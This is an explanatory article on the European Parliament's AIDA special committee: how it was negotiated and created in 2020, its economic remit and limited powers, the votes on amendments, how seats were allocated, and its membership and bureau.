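# The European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA): Creation, Mandate and Membership

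## What is a special committee, and why did the European Parliament want one on AI?

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament that studied artificial intelligence from September 2020 to March 2022. It could write reports and make recommendations but not adopt laws. The Parliament's political groups negotiated for about five months before creating it, and they decided which group would lead it well before agreeing on what it would study.

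The Parliament is the directly elected institution of the European Union. It shares most lawmaking with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and both normally work from proposals by the European Commission, the EU's executive. In February 2020, after the British members had left, the Parliament had 705 members (MEPs). Most MEPs belong to a political group, an alliance of members from different countries with similar politics. The seven groups at the time were the centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D, the liberal Renew Europe, the far-right ID, Greens/EFA, the conservative ECR and the left-wing GUE/NGL. The EPP, the S&D and Renew were the largest and together held a clear majority of seats.

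### How the Parliament divides its work

Standing committees prepare legislation. Each covers a policy field, such as industry or legal affairs. Its members amend the Commission's proposals and vote on a text before it goes to the full Parliament, called the plenary. Committees also write own-initiative reports, which are non-binding and don't require a legislative proposal. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's online law service, there were 20 standing committees in 2021, each with between 25 and 81 full members. Each committee's political make-up reflects that of the plenary, according to the European Parliament's website.

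A special committee is outside this system. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 207* (2020), the plenary can set one up at any time, and must fix its responsibilities, number of members and term in the same decision. The term may not exceed 12 months unless the plenary extends it before it runs out. The rule also bars special committees from delivering opinions to other committees. Standing committees use opinions to suggest amendments to bills that another committee leads on, so a special committee has no formal way to take part in the legislative process.

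Committees of inquiry have a narrower purpose. They investigate alleged breaches of EU law, or maladministration in applying it, and a quarter of all MEPs must ask for one. The European Parliament's current *Rule 215* (2025) allows them to request documents, invite witnesses and go on fact-finding missions to member states. A study for the European Parliament (2020) found that it had "scarcely used" its right of inquiry since 1981. Poptcheva (2016), in *Parliament's committees of inquiry and special committees*, partly explained this by noting that an inquiry cannot gather evidence on a general subject, whereas a special committee can look into anything, using the same methods of investigation without the formal powers. A study of AI could hardly have taken the form of an inquiry, since there was almost no EU law on AI to breach.

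Neither kind of temporary committee can adopt legislative texts. In 2024, MEPs changed the rules to also allow temporary committees with legislative powers, for packages of laws that fall to several standing committees at once, according to Euronews' *How will the next European Parliament work differently* (2024).

The Conference of Presidents, made up of the President of Parliament and the chairs of the political groups, proposes new committees. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 27* (2023), it proposes the composition and competence of committees to the plenary and authorises own-initiative reports. According to the Parliament's page *The political bodies of the European Parliament*, it decides by consensus or by a vote weighted by the size of each chair's group. The EPP, the S&D and Renew could therefore carry a decision if they agreed.

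### The share-out of posts

On 24 January 2020, Global Data Review's *European Parliament to launch AI and digital affairs committee* reported an MEP's announcement that the Parliament would have its first special committee on digital affairs and artificial intelligence. The announcement was premature, because the Conference of Presidents had still not made a decision at the start of February. Agence Europe's *Talks in European Parliament for creation of special parliamentary committees* described discussions at that time on special committees for AI and for disinformation, as well as a cancer forum and a tax forum. Agence Europe is a Brussels news agency that covers the EU institutions daily. Most of the public evidence on what each political group wanted comes from its reporters, who relied largely on unnamed people inside the Parliament.

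The idea came from Klaus Welle, who headed the Parliament's administration as Secretary-General, and Antonio Tajani, an EPP member and former President of Parliament. They first thought of a working group on digital issues, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees* (18 February). Manfred Weber, the chair of the EPP group, adapted the suggestion to his own priority, the fight against cancer. The leaders of the three largest groups then agreed on three special committees. Each group got a "pre-emption right" over one committee, which gave it first claim on either the chair or the rapporteur, the MEP who drafts a committee's report and steers it to a vote. The EPP took cancer, the S&D took disinformation, and Renew took AI and digital business.

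In early March, Petitjean and Fontana gave a slightly different account in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*. They wrote that Welle and Tajani had themselves suggested special committees on the major issues of the day, with the chairs going to the three most powerful groups. By then the division of chairs was settled, and Petitjean and Fontana thought it was the only certain thing in the negotiation. The S&D had also secured the chair of a new subcommittee on taxation, a permanent body attached to the Economic and Monetary Affairs committee. The deal held for the AI committee, whose members elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Renew MEP, as chair when they first met in September.

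If this second account is right, dividing up the chairs was part of the plan from the outset. There were three large groups and three special committees, which does not look like a coincidence. The groups had just failed to negotiate a joint work programme, and the committees were perhaps something they could still do together. This does not mean the subjects were a pretext, and there was a fairly good argument for a new body on AI.

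### The AI work already under way

The argument for a committee started from the Commission's timetable. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published four documents: a general strategy called *Shaping Europe's digital future*, a data strategy, a White Paper on AI, and a report on safety and liability for AI, connected devices and robots. The White Paper, a consultation document, recommended a risk-based approach, with extra obligations and advance checks for the most hazardous applications.

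A draft mandate for the special committee was circulating about two weeks before the package came out. Petitjean and Hansens reported in *Imminent negotiations in European Parliament on creation of special 'artificial intelligence' committee* that the committee's main task would be to examine the package in a coordinated manner. It could also analyse the effects of AI on skills, financial technology, education, health, transport and agriculture, a range too wide for any one standing committee. Parliament's eventual decision gave much the same reason, calling for a "holistic approach providing a common, long-term position", as quoted in CAIDP's *AI Committee of European Parliament Begins Work*.

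Coordination was difficult because the standing committees had already started their own work on AI. The Internal Market committee had adopted a draft resolution on automated decision-making on 23 January, which Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* summarised as a call for a risk-based approach. The plenary passed it on 12 February, while the groups were still negotiating over the special committee, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence* (2020). The Commission's package came out a week later, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, was due to present it that afternoon to a joint meeting of the Industry and Internal Market committees, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence and digital initiatives to be scrutinised by MEPs on Wednesday*. The Civil Liberties committee held a hearing on AI in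 policing and criminal justice the same week. Renew Europe's *Ethical considerations must come first in Europe’s AI strategy* (2020) quoted Tudorache, the group's lead on AI in that committee, on the hearing.

Several standing committees' reports were also in progress. In May and June 2020, eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* listed five of them:

- civil liability for AI (Axel Voss, EPP);
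- intellectual property (Stéphane Séjourné, Renew);
- international law, including military uses (Gilles Lebreton, ID);
- ethics (Ibán García del Blanco, S&D);
- criminal law and policing (Tudor Ciuhodaru, S&D).

Some of this work began before the deal on the special committees. The Legal Affairs committee had appointed Lebreton on 27 January, according to the procedure file in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*. García del Blanco's draft went as far as including the full text of a proposed EU regulation on AI ethics and a plan for a European agency to go with it.

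Most of the trouble over AIDA arose because someone needed to take an overall view of AI, but MEPs in at least four groups were already responsible for parts of the subject.

### The disputes over powers, scope and size

Greens/EFA led the opposition to the plan. The group feared that the new bodies would weaken the standing committees, and Agence Europe found MEPs in each of the three largest groups who agreed. The Greens had also received no chairs, which may have strengthened their opposition, but that cannot explain the dissent within groups that had benefited from the allocation. An MEP with an AI report in the Legal Affairs committee had reason to object to a rival committee, whichever group chaired it.

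The draft mandate already required the special committee to respect the existing division of competences and not encroach on standing committees active on AI, among which Petitjean and Hansens mentioned Legal Affairs, Industry and Consumer Protection. The special committee would have no legislative power and could at most adopt an own-initiative report. This draft was circulating before Agence Europe reported the objections, so these assurances had evidently not persuaded everyone. Although the draft protected the standing committees' files, a well-publicised new committee could still draw attention, expert witnesses and some of the political credit away from them.

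This dispute overlapped with one over the committee's scope. Renew wanted the committee to cover digital affairs as well as AI, while the S&D wanted AI alone. In mid-February the EPP also thought the proposed scope too limited, but by March the reported dispute was between Renew and the S&D. Petitjean and Fontana offered one reason, which was that work on digital policy had already begun, above all on the planned law on digital services, and had produced a "plethora" of own-initiative reports shared out among the groups. They don't make clear whose position this explains, but it fits the S&D's much better, since a committee with a general digital remit would have interfered with all those reports, and one confined to AI with fewer of them.

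Agence Europe reported no reason for Renew's position. Renew was going to chair the committee and may have wanted the larger platform that a wider remit would have given it, though this is an inference. The group could also point to its position paper on AI, which it had published in the week before the Commission's package and mentioned in Renew Europe's *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020).

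The groups also disagreed, to a lesser extent, about the committee's size. The draft mandate provided for 30 to 35 members. An observer told Agence Europe that the S&D wanted more and the EPP fewer, but gave no motive for either. The number matters to the groups because it determines how many of their MEPs can sit on the committee. With 33 seats, there is roughly one for every 21 members of the Parliament.

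By early March the talks were stuck on the title of the AI committee, and Petitjean and Fontana expected the question to return to the Conference of Presidents, perhaps on 11 March. The agreement came three months after that date, when the Covid-19 pandemic had displaced most other business. Agence Europe had warned in February that MEPs might miss their chance to take part in the debate if they waited too long. The Commission twice extended its public consultation on the White Paper, from 19 May to 31 May and then to 14 June (Agence Europe, *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14*, 2020), but the consultation still closed before the committee existed.

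### The agreement of 11 June 2020

On Thursday 11 June the Conference of Presidents agreed on the three special committees, the tax subcommittee and a committee of inquiry into animal transport. Each special committee was to have 33 members, within the range in the February draft. The S&D got its way on scope, as the AI committee would not extend to digital business "as Renew Europe had hoped", according to Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees*. The plenary approved the package a week later by a large majority.

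The standing committees also received assurances. The Conference of Presidents tabled the proposal for the cancer committee on the same day as AIDA's. Under that text, the European Parliament's *Proposal for a decision on setting up a special committee* (2020), the cancer committee had to present any recommendation to the competent standing committee, whose powers, staff and resources would "remain unchanged". AIDA likewise had to submit its evaluation of EU objectives to the standing committees. In practice, the standing committees kept their AI work. That autumn the Legal Affairs committee adopted its reports on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*.

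Renew's president, Dacian Cioloș, welcomed the new committees despite the loss of the broader title. In ALDE Party's *Renew Europe pushes for new EP Special Committees* (2020), dated 16 June, he spoke of the need for a strong approach to "Artificial intelligence and digital", as though that title had been kept. Only the phrase "in a Digital Age" remained, and it is unclear whether it made any difference.

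In the committee's name, "in a digital age" describes the setting and AI is the only subject of study. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* used similar wording, giving the committee the task of analysing the impact of "artificial intelligence in the digital age" on the economy. The obvious source is "A Europe fit for the digital age", the Commission's slogan for its digital policy, which the decision also used as the name of the roadmap that AIDA was to write. Whether someone chose the phrase to console Renew is not on record, and the slogan is enough to explain it.

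The phrase still let the committee look beyond AI. Two of the four Commission documents that AIDA had to take as its starting point, the data strategy and *Shaping Europe's digital future*, deal with much more than AI. The committee could therefore hardly avoid data and digital policy in general, but it had to approach them through AI. Renew had lost digital affairs as a separate subject, and with it any claim on the reports about digital services that other MEPs already held.

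## What did Parliament decide in June 2020, and what could the committee do?

The plenary created AIDA on 18 June 2020 by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. MEPs first rejected all fifteen amendments, so the text stayed as the Conference of Presidents had tabled it a week earlier. The decision, numbered P9_TA(2020)0162, gave the committee four tasks, 33 members and a term of twelve months.

### The four tasks

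The European Parliament published a summary of the decision, and the VPH Institute, which promotes computer modelling in medicine, published its own list of the committee's tasks. The two differ only in small points of wording. The committee had to:

- analyse how AI would affect the EU economy in future, in particular in industry, energy, agriculture, transport, tourism, defence, the environment, health, education, skills, employment, financial technology and online public services;
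- investigate the challenges of putting AI to use, and what it adds to business value and growth;
- analyse how countries outside the EU approach AI, and how this could complement the EU's own actions;
- submit to the standing committees an evaluation setting out common EU objectives for the medium and long term, with the major steps needed to reach them.

The list of thirteen fields is longer than the six that Agence Europe had reported from the February draft, and the words "in particular" meant it was not exhaustive. Standing committees already covered most of these fields. AIDA's job was to examine them together, with the economy as the common theme. The long list also gave many outside groups a reason to follow the committee. The VPH Institute, for example, hoped that AIDA's work would create opportunities for the Avicenna Alliance, which wants more computer modelling and simulation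 in health.

Parliament asked the committee to examine how third countries could help complement EU action on AI. This emphasis is odd, because political debate about AI in other countries often concerns competition. The committee could still compare the EU with the United States or China, since it could hardly describe their approaches without doing so.

The evaluation was the most demanding of the four tasks. Its starting point had to be the Commission's four documents of February 2020, including the White Paper on AI. It also had to include a roadmap on "A Europe fit for the digital age" to provide the EU with "a strategic plan". In its press release on the new committees, the European Parliament described a narrower roadmap, with objectives for the EU "in the field of AI". That description fits the committee's title better, but the decision uses the Commission's name for its whole digital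 policy. On either reading, 33 MEPs had a year to write a long-term strategy for the EU, and the Commission could act without waiting for it.

### Seats, term and safeguards for the standing committees

The legal basis was Rule 207(1), according to Parltrack's *Setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2020), a page on a website that republishes Parliament's procedural data. The twelve months started after the day of the vote. In the European Parliament's *Setting up a special committee on beating cancer* (2020), the proposal for one of AIDA's sister committees, the Conference of Presidents specified that the term would run from the committee's first meeting. AIDA's dates fit the same rule, since it first met in September 2020 and finished in March 2022, eighteen months later, which was the full length of its extended term. The summer of 2020 therefore delayed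 the start of the committee's work but did not shorten its term.

Parliament's summary of the AIDA decision does not include the cancer proposal's guarantee on the standing committees' powers, staff and resources. The Conference of Presidents may well have included the same guarantee for AIDA, since the two proposals were negotiated together and the February draft had already barred AIDA from encroaching on other committees. The VPH Institute introduces its list as AIDA's "strictly responsibilities", which looks like a slip for "strictly defined responsibilities". If so, the drafters wanted to leave the committee little room to add its own tasks.

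### The votes on the amendments

Of the 705 MEPs, 687 took part in the final vote, and about 84 per cent of them voted in favour. But AIDA drew more abstentions than any other body Parliament created that week. Greens/EFA tabled ten amendments to the AIDA proposal and GUE/NGL tabled five, while the cancer committee faced none. The roll-call results from the European Parliament (2020) were as follows.

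| Part of the text | Amendment | Group | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1(a) | 6 | Greens/EFA | 70 | 610 | 5 |
| Paragraph 1(d) | 7 | Greens/EFA | 117 | 540 | 28 |
| Paragraph 3 | 8 | Greens/EFA | 243 | 436 | 6 |
| Paragraph 4 | 9 (deletion) | Greens/EFA | 140 | 542 | 3 |
| Paragraph 4 | 13 | GUE/NGL | 205 | 474 | 6 |
| Paragraph 6 | 10 (deletion) | Greens/EFA | 134 | 540 | 11 |
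| Paragraph 6 | 14 | GUE/NGL | 131 | 541 | 13 |
| Paragraph 9 | 15 | GUE/NGL | 48 | 632 | 5 |
| Recital A | 1 | Greens/EFA | 214 | 461 | 10 |
| Recital C | 2 | Greens/EFA | 206 | 470 | 9 |
| Recital C | 11 | GUE/NGL | 133 | 535 | 17 |
| Recital D | 3 | Greens/EFA | 202 | 470 | 13 |
| Recital E | 4 | Greens/EFA | 210 | 466 | 9 |
| Recital E | 12 | GUE/NGL | 45 | 633 | 7 |
| Recital F | 5 | Greens/EFA | 210 | 470 | 5 |

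Recitals are the opening statements in which Parliament gives its reasons for a decision. Paragraph 1 lists the four tasks, including the impact on the economy at point (a) and the evaluation for the standing committees at point (d). No group tried to amend the tasks on business value or third countries.

The published results give each amendment's author and place in the text, but not its wording. Only the effect of amendments 9 and 10 is clear. They are marked D, which means deletion in the key to the European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2020), so Greens/EFA wanted to remove paragraphs 4 and 6. The cancer proposal is not a reliable guide to what those paragraphs contained, because it had eight numbered paragraphs and AIDA's had at least nine, so their numbering may not match.

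Greens/EFA and GUE/NGL together had a little over 100 MEPs, but seven of the fifteen amendments won more than 200 votes, so about half or more of the votes for those seven must have come from outside the two groups. Amendment 8, to paragraph 3, came closest to passing, but 97 MEPs would have had to change sides.

Many of these critics still voted to set up the committee. Amendment 8, which would have changed paragraph 3, had 243 supporters, but only 113 MEPs opposed the final decision or abstained on it. Even allowing for absences, more than a hundred MEPs must have voted for the amendment and then for the decision with paragraph 3 unchanged. They objected to the decision's terms, but not strongly enough to reject the committee.

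### The date of the decision

Sources give three different dates for the vote. The final edition of Parliament's decision is dated 18 June, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament creates Subcommittee on Taxation, three special committees* also reported that MEPs approved the new bodies on 18 June. Parliament's procedure file gives 17 June, and Wired-Gov, a British site that carries official news, gives 19 June.

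The confusion arose from the way Parliament voted during the pandemic. MEPs received ballot papers to sign and had a fixed period in which to vote, and the results came hours later. On 17 June, for example, the first voting session ran from 16.30 to 17.45, and the President promised the results for 20.15 (European Parliament, *Première session de vote*, 2020, part of the verbatim record). Parliament then published the results of all three days, 17 to 19 June, in a single annex (European Parliament, *Rezultatele voturilor*, 2020, Romanian edition).

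The 17 June date is probably just the date of the opening day. The file for another resolution in the same annex, on the Czech prime minister's conflicts of interest, has the same problem. Parltrack's *Resolution on the reopening of the investigation against the Prime Minister* (2020) dates Parliament's decision to 17 June and the motion to 18 June, but MEPs could not have adopted the motion before it was tabled. The order of the annex is also evidence against 17 June for AIDA. The two immunity cases from the first voting session are items 3 and 4, while the AIDA decision comes between items 30 and 32.

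The adopted text is dated 18 June, which is the date to use for the vote. Parliament was still announcing results on Friday 19 June, according to the European Parliament's *Announcement of voting results* (2020). EuChemS's *New special European Parliament committees* says only that Parliament "announced" on 19 June that it had set up the committees. Writers who date the vote itself to 19 June most likely used the date of the announcement.

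### An economic remit

None of the four tasks mentions fundamental rights, discrimination, privacy or democracy. Safety appears only in the title of the Commission's report on safety and liability. The list of fields includes defence, but under the heading of AI's impact on the economy. It leaves out policing, the courts and border control, where AI can affect people's rights most directly.

One of the sixteen tasks in the Conference of Presidents' proposal for the cancer committee concerned patients' rights over their personal data and their right not to suffer discrimination, including when they return to work. AIDA's mandate had no equivalent task, although privacy and discrimination are at least as important to AI policy as to cancer policy.

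One likely reason is that the standing committees were already doing this work. According to eucrim, Ibán García del Blanco's draft on AI ethics for the Legal Affairs committee proposed a regulation whose principles included risk assessment, safety features, safeguards against bias and limits on biometric recognition. Other MEPs were handling criminal law and civil liability. With an explicit remit for rights and safety, AIDA would have repeated much of this work, and the standing committees were already worried about a rival. Fewer reports were in progress on the economic effects of AI, though the drafters never publicly explained why they chose that focus.

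The remit allowed AIDA to discuss rights. To evaluate the White Paper's risk-based approach, the committee had to ask which applications were hazardous and to whom. It could also treat discrimination or loss of privacy as one of the "challenges" of deploying AI. But the decision did not require it to consider discrimination, as it did with tourism.

This was a weakness in a committee meant to take a "holistic approach". The economic benefits of AI and the risks to rights often come from the same systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A committee that studied only how such software affects employment and growth would have lacked the information about rights it needed to recommend a policy.

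### The limit on its powers, and the AI Act

AIDA's main instrument was the own-initiative report, as Petitjean and Fontana had reported in March. The committee could gather evidence, question experts and put recommendations to the plenary. Recommendations that MEPs approved became Parliament's position, but they did not bind the Commission or the member states.

Special committees may not deliver opinions, so AIDA had no formal part in the Legal Affairs committee's report on AI ethics (European Parliament, 2020), one of Parliament's main texts on AI. Parliament had created AIDA to take an overall view of AI, and AIDA had started work by the time Legal Affairs adopted the report that autumn. The report drew on formal opinions from seven other standing committees: Foreign Affairs, Internal Market, Transport, Civil Liberties, Employment, Environment and Culture.

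The same limit applied to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, seven months after AIDA first met. No special committee could have taken the bill under the rules then in force, so its referral to standing committees was not a judgement on AIDA's work. Several standing committees had a claim to lead on the bill, and the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees eventually did so jointly.

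AIDA could hear witnesses on the proposed AI Act and comment on it in its own report. As a committee, it could not amend the proposal, send the lead committees an opinion or take part in the negotiations with the Council. It also ceased to exist in March 2022, more than a year before Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023.

The proposal also made AIDA's task harder. Parliament had told the committee to start from the White Paper, in which the Commission asked what kind of rules the EU should have. The Commission then answered that question with a draft law while AIDA was still at work. The committee's recommendations on regulation could still influence MEPs as they considered the bill, but they came too late to shape the Commission's proposal.

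AIDA members who also sat on one of the lead committees had more influence on the AI Act than AIDA itself did. Dragoș Tudorache, AIDA's chair, became one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the Act through his seat on the Civil Liberties committee. The other was Brando Benifei, an S&D member of the Internal Market committee.

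## Who sat on the committee, and how were they chosen?

The plenary set the number of seats. Each political group got seats in proportion to its number of MEPs and chose its own members to fill them, as The Parliament Magazine explained when the names came out in July 2020. Non-attached MEPs, who belong to no group, also had a share. The groups sent the names to the President of Parliament, who announced them without a plenary vote.

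### How the groups divided 33 seats

With 705 MEPs and 33 seats, a group was due one seat for every 21.4 of its members. The EPP had 187 members, according to the EPP Group (2020), so its exact share was 187 × 33 ÷ 705, or 8.75 seats. The table gives the same calculation for every group, using group sizes after the British members left in February 2020. One or two MEPs may have changed groups by July.

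| Group | MEPs | Exact share | Seats on AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 187 | 8.75 | 9 |
| S&D | 147 | 6.88 | 7 |
| Renew Europe | 98 | 4.59 | 5 |
| ID | 76 | 3.56 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 67 | 3.14 | 3 |
| ECR | 62 | 2.90 | 3 |
| GUE/NGL | 39 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Non-attached | 29 | 1.36 | 1 |

Rounding every share to the nearest whole number gives 34 seats, one too many. ID received one seat fewer than this rounding would give it. Its fraction (0.56) was the smallest of those above a half, just below Renew's (0.59), and with one fewer MEP Renew would have had a smaller fraction than ID. The minutes do not give the method, but a common one produces exactly the same result. Each group first gets the whole number of seats in its share, and the five remaining seats go to the groups with the largest fractions.

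The special committees on cancer and foreign interference also had 33 seats, and the groups divided them in the same way. ID therefore lost the same fraction of a seat on each committee, and held nine seats across the three when its size would have justified between ten and eleven.

### The members

Parliament announced the members on 10 July 2020 and listed them in an annex to that day's record, the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2020).

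| Group | Full members, July 2020 |
|---|---|
| EPP (9) | Anna-Michelle Asimakopoulou, Maria da Graça Carvalho, Pilar del Castillo Vera, Geoffroy Didier, Eva Maydell, Radosław Sikorski, Riho Terras, Edina Tóth, Axel Voss |
| S&D (7) | Brando Benifei, Ibán García del Blanco, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, Sven Mikser, Dan Nica, Christel Schaldemose, Birgit Sippel |
| Renew Europe (5) | Andrus Ansip, Svenja Hahn, Stéphane Séjourné, Susana Solís Pérez, Dragoș Tudorache |
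| ID (3) | Christine Anderson, Jordan Bardella, Alessandra Basso |
| Greens/EFA (3) | David Cormand, Alexandra Geese, Kim van Sparrentak |
| ECR (3) | Adam Bielan, Geert Bourgeois, Kosma Złotowski |
| GUE/NGL (2) | Elena Kountoura, Emmanuel Maurel |
| Non-attached (1) | Miroslav Radačovský |

The formula allocates seats among political groups without regard to nationality. The 33 members came from 16 of the 27 member states, with five each from Germany and France. Three of Estonia's seven MEPs (Ansip, Mikser and Terras) sat on AIDA. Each belonged to a different group, so this was probably not planned, though Estonia's reputation for digital government may have helped.

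Groups also named substitutes, who can vote when a full member of their group is absent. This mattered most to the small groups. In the March 2022 vote on the committee's final report, substitutes for Kountoura and Maurel cast both of the left-wing group's votes, according to the roll call reprinted in a 2024 EPP Group brochure on AIDA. Membership was otherwise stable, as 28 of the 33 MEPs on the July 2020 list took part in that vote.

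### Experience and overlap with the standing committees

Ansip had the most relevant experience. He had been prime minister of Estonia and then a vice-president of the Commission, holding the digital single market portfolio, as Science|Business' *European Parliament names MEPs on artificial intelligence, cancer plan and foreign interference* (2020) noted. That portfolio covered much of the wider digital policy that Renew had failed to get into AIDA's mandate. The Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, while he was in office.

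Other members had experience in some of the many fields the mandate covered. Sikorski had been foreign minister and defence minister of Poland, and Mikser had held both posts in Estonia. Terras had commanded the Estonian armed forces. Carvalho had been Portugal's science minister and del Castillo Vera Spain's education minister.

Many members also worked on AI or digital policy in the standing committees:

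- **Industry:** Nica, Carvalho and del Castillo Vera. Nica was also the S&D's coordinator there.
- **Internal Market:** Schaldemose and Bielan, who were coordinators for the S&D and the ECR according to Agence Europe's *Updated list of political group coordinators in European Parliament's parliamentary committees*, along with Geese, Hahn and Ansip. Ansip became the committee's first vice-chair in October 2020.
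- **Legal Affairs:** Voss, a vice-chair and the EPP's lead member, whose biography in the OECD's *Axel Voss* also mentions his work on data protection and as rapporteur on the reform of EU copyright law. García del Blanco and Séjourné were writing AI reports for the same committee.
- **Civil Liberties:** Tudorache and Sippel, with Voss as a substitute.

When Parliament created AIDA, five MEPs had AI reports in progress. Three of them became full members of the committee: Voss (civil liability), García del Blanco (ethics) and Séjourné (intellectual property). Of the other two, Tudor Ciuhodaru joined the cancer committee, and Gilles Lebreton was not one of ID's three full members on AIDA.

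The standing committees had feared that AIDA would take over their work, and these appointments made that less likely. Voss, for example, had no reason to let AIDA undermine his own report on liability. The groups may have chosen these members to protect their files, or because they already knew the subject. The overlap gave AIDA expertise from the start and let it follow work on which it could not formally give an opinion. But a committee meant to take a fresh, overall view of AI relied heavily on people who had already taken positions on parts of it.

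### The first meeting and the bureau

AIDA held its constitutive meeting in Brussels on Wednesday 23 September 2020. Pilar del Castillo Vera, the provisional chair, opened it at 9.13, according to the European Parliament's *Procès verbal* (2020). The only substantial business was to elect a bureau, and members chose all five officers by acclamation, meaning without a ballot:

- Chair: Dragoș Tudorache (Renew, Romania)
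- First vice-chair: Miapetra Kumpula-Natri (S&D, Finland)
- Second vice-chair: Geoffroy Didier (EPP, France)
- Third vice-chair: Edina Tóth (EPP, Hungary)
- Fourth vice-chair: Birgit Sippel (S&D, Germany)

The attendance record lists 27 full members and 16 substitutes. It puts Bourgeois and van Sparrentak among the substitutes, although both were full members on the July list and at the final vote. This may be a clerical error, and it did not affect the elections.

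The EPP, the S&D and Renew held 21 of the committee's 33 seats, or 64 per cent, but took all five posts in the bureau. ID, Greens/EFA, ECR, GUE/NGL and the non-attached members had none. Renew's claim to the chair came from the deal on the special committees, and the acclamations suggest that the groups had settled all five posts before the meeting.

A proportional division of the five posts would have been slightly different. Parliament's groups often share out posts by the d'Hondt method, which divides each group's size by one, two, three and so on, and gives the posts to the highest results. The EPP would have won two posts (187 and 93.5), and the S&D (147), Renew (98) and ID (76) one each, with ID narrowly ahead of the S&D's second result (73.5). The Greens, who had led the opposition to the special committees, were too small to win a post this way. However, the groups don't normally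 apply the method to a single committee's bureau, and the larger groups had been keeping ID out of committee chairs since 2019.

The smaller groups could have been included. The foreign interference committee gave a vice-chair post to Dace Melbārde of the ECR when it filled its remaining posts a month later, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Movers and shakers* (2020).

### What the chair wanted

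Tudorache set out his priorities in the European Parliament's press release after the meeting. The first was AI that "works for the wellbeing of our citizens", which for him meant respecting their rights, eliminating bias and discrimination, and helping business to thrive. He also wanted the committee to look at "AI diplomacy" and at how to support a European approach internationally, alongside partners with similar values. He said AIDA would look beyond regulation and work on a medium- and long-term strategic plan.

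Only the last of these came straight from the mandate. Tudorache named rights and discrimination, which the mandate left out, before economic prosperity. His reading of the mandate mattered because, as chair, he could influence which subjects the committee discussed. His emphasis on diplomacy also went beyond the mandate's task of analysing other countries' approaches. It matched his other work, since he sat on the Foreign Affairs committee, the defence subcommittee and the delegation for relations with the United States, according to an interview by the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics (TUM IEAI).

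### Coordinators and rapporteur

Much of a committee's bargaining takes place between the political groups' coordinators, who speak for their groups in the committee and organise their work there. The EPP elected Eva Maydell as its AIDA coordinator on 9 September, two weeks before the first meeting, with Riho Terras as her deputy. Ibán García del Blanco was the S&D's coordinator, according to the S&D Group's *The rise of AI must not mean leaving workers behind*. Svenja Hahn coordinated for Renew, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China's *Svenja Hahn MEP*, and Alexandra Geese for the Greens, according to Greens/EFA's *Alexandra Geese* (2023). Geese's post gave the Greens a place in these negotiations even though they had no seat in the bureau, which chairs the meetings.

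Axel Voss became rapporteur and was already speaking in that role at a meeting on 14 January 2021, according to the European Parliament's *Procès verbal* (2021). Renew had first claim on only one of the two posts and took the chair, which left the report to another group. This was a large concession because the report was the committee's main product. Tudorache ran the meetings and represented AIDA in public, while Voss wrote the first draft of its recommendations.

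In its 2024 brochure, the EPP Group claimed that it "took the lead" and had guided AIDA to complete its tasks. The brochure is openly partisan and came out three months before a European election. The EPP had the most seats and the rapporteur, Voss, but its nine votes out of 33 were not enough to adopt a text, so he needed support from other groups for every part of the report.

### The 34th seat

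On 8 July 2021 Parliament raised the number of AIDA members from 33 to 34. The same decision, the European Parliament's *Composition numérique des commissions spéciales et de la commission d'enquête* (2021), added one seat each to the cancer and foreign interference committees, bringing each to 34, and one to the inquiry into animal transport, bringing it to 31. Parliament gave no reason in the text, noting only that the Conference of Presidents had proposed the change.

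The most likely cause is that Fidesz, then Hungary's governing party, left the EPP group in March 2021, and its twelve MEPs became non-attached. If nothing else had changed, the EPP's exact share of 33 seats would have fallen from 8.75 to 8.19, and the non-attached members' share would have risen from 1.36 to 1.92. Parliament would then have had good reason to give the non-attached a second seat, either by taking one from the EPP or by adding one to the committee.

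The membership fits the second option. At the final vote in March 2022, the EPP still had nine full members, and two others were non-attached: Radačovský and Ernő Schaller-Baross of Fidesz. All four committees also gained a seat, which suggests a general cause, such as a change in the size of the groups, rather than a need specific to AI. This evidence is circumstantial, but no other explanation fits the numbers as well.

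Edina Tóth of Fidesz was still acting as vice-chair in January 2021 but later lost her place on AIDA. By 25 May, the Croatian MEP Karlo Ressler was attending as a full member for the EPP, according to the European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2021), and the EPP Group's brochure lists him as vice-chair. The EPP had therefore filled Tóth's place before Parliament created the 34th seat, and it kept both of its posts in the bureau.

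### Later posts in AI law

Several of AIDA's members went on to shape AI law. Hahn negotiated the AI Act alongside its two rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei. In October 2024 Benifei became co-chair of the Parliament group that monitors the Act's implementation (Kroet, 2024, *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*). Maydell and del Castillo Vera co-chaired an informal cross-party group on AI and digital policy (European Parliament, 2024, *Interfraktionelle Arbeitsgruppe Künstliche Intelligenz und Digitalisierung*).

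Two members later joined the European Commission. Henna Virkkunen, an EPP substitute who attended the first meeting, became its executive vice-president for technology in December 2024, with responsibility for the office that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Séjourné became executive vice-president for industrial strategy at the same time. Roberta Metsola, another substitute at the first meeting, became President of Parliament in January 2022, two months before AIDA finished.

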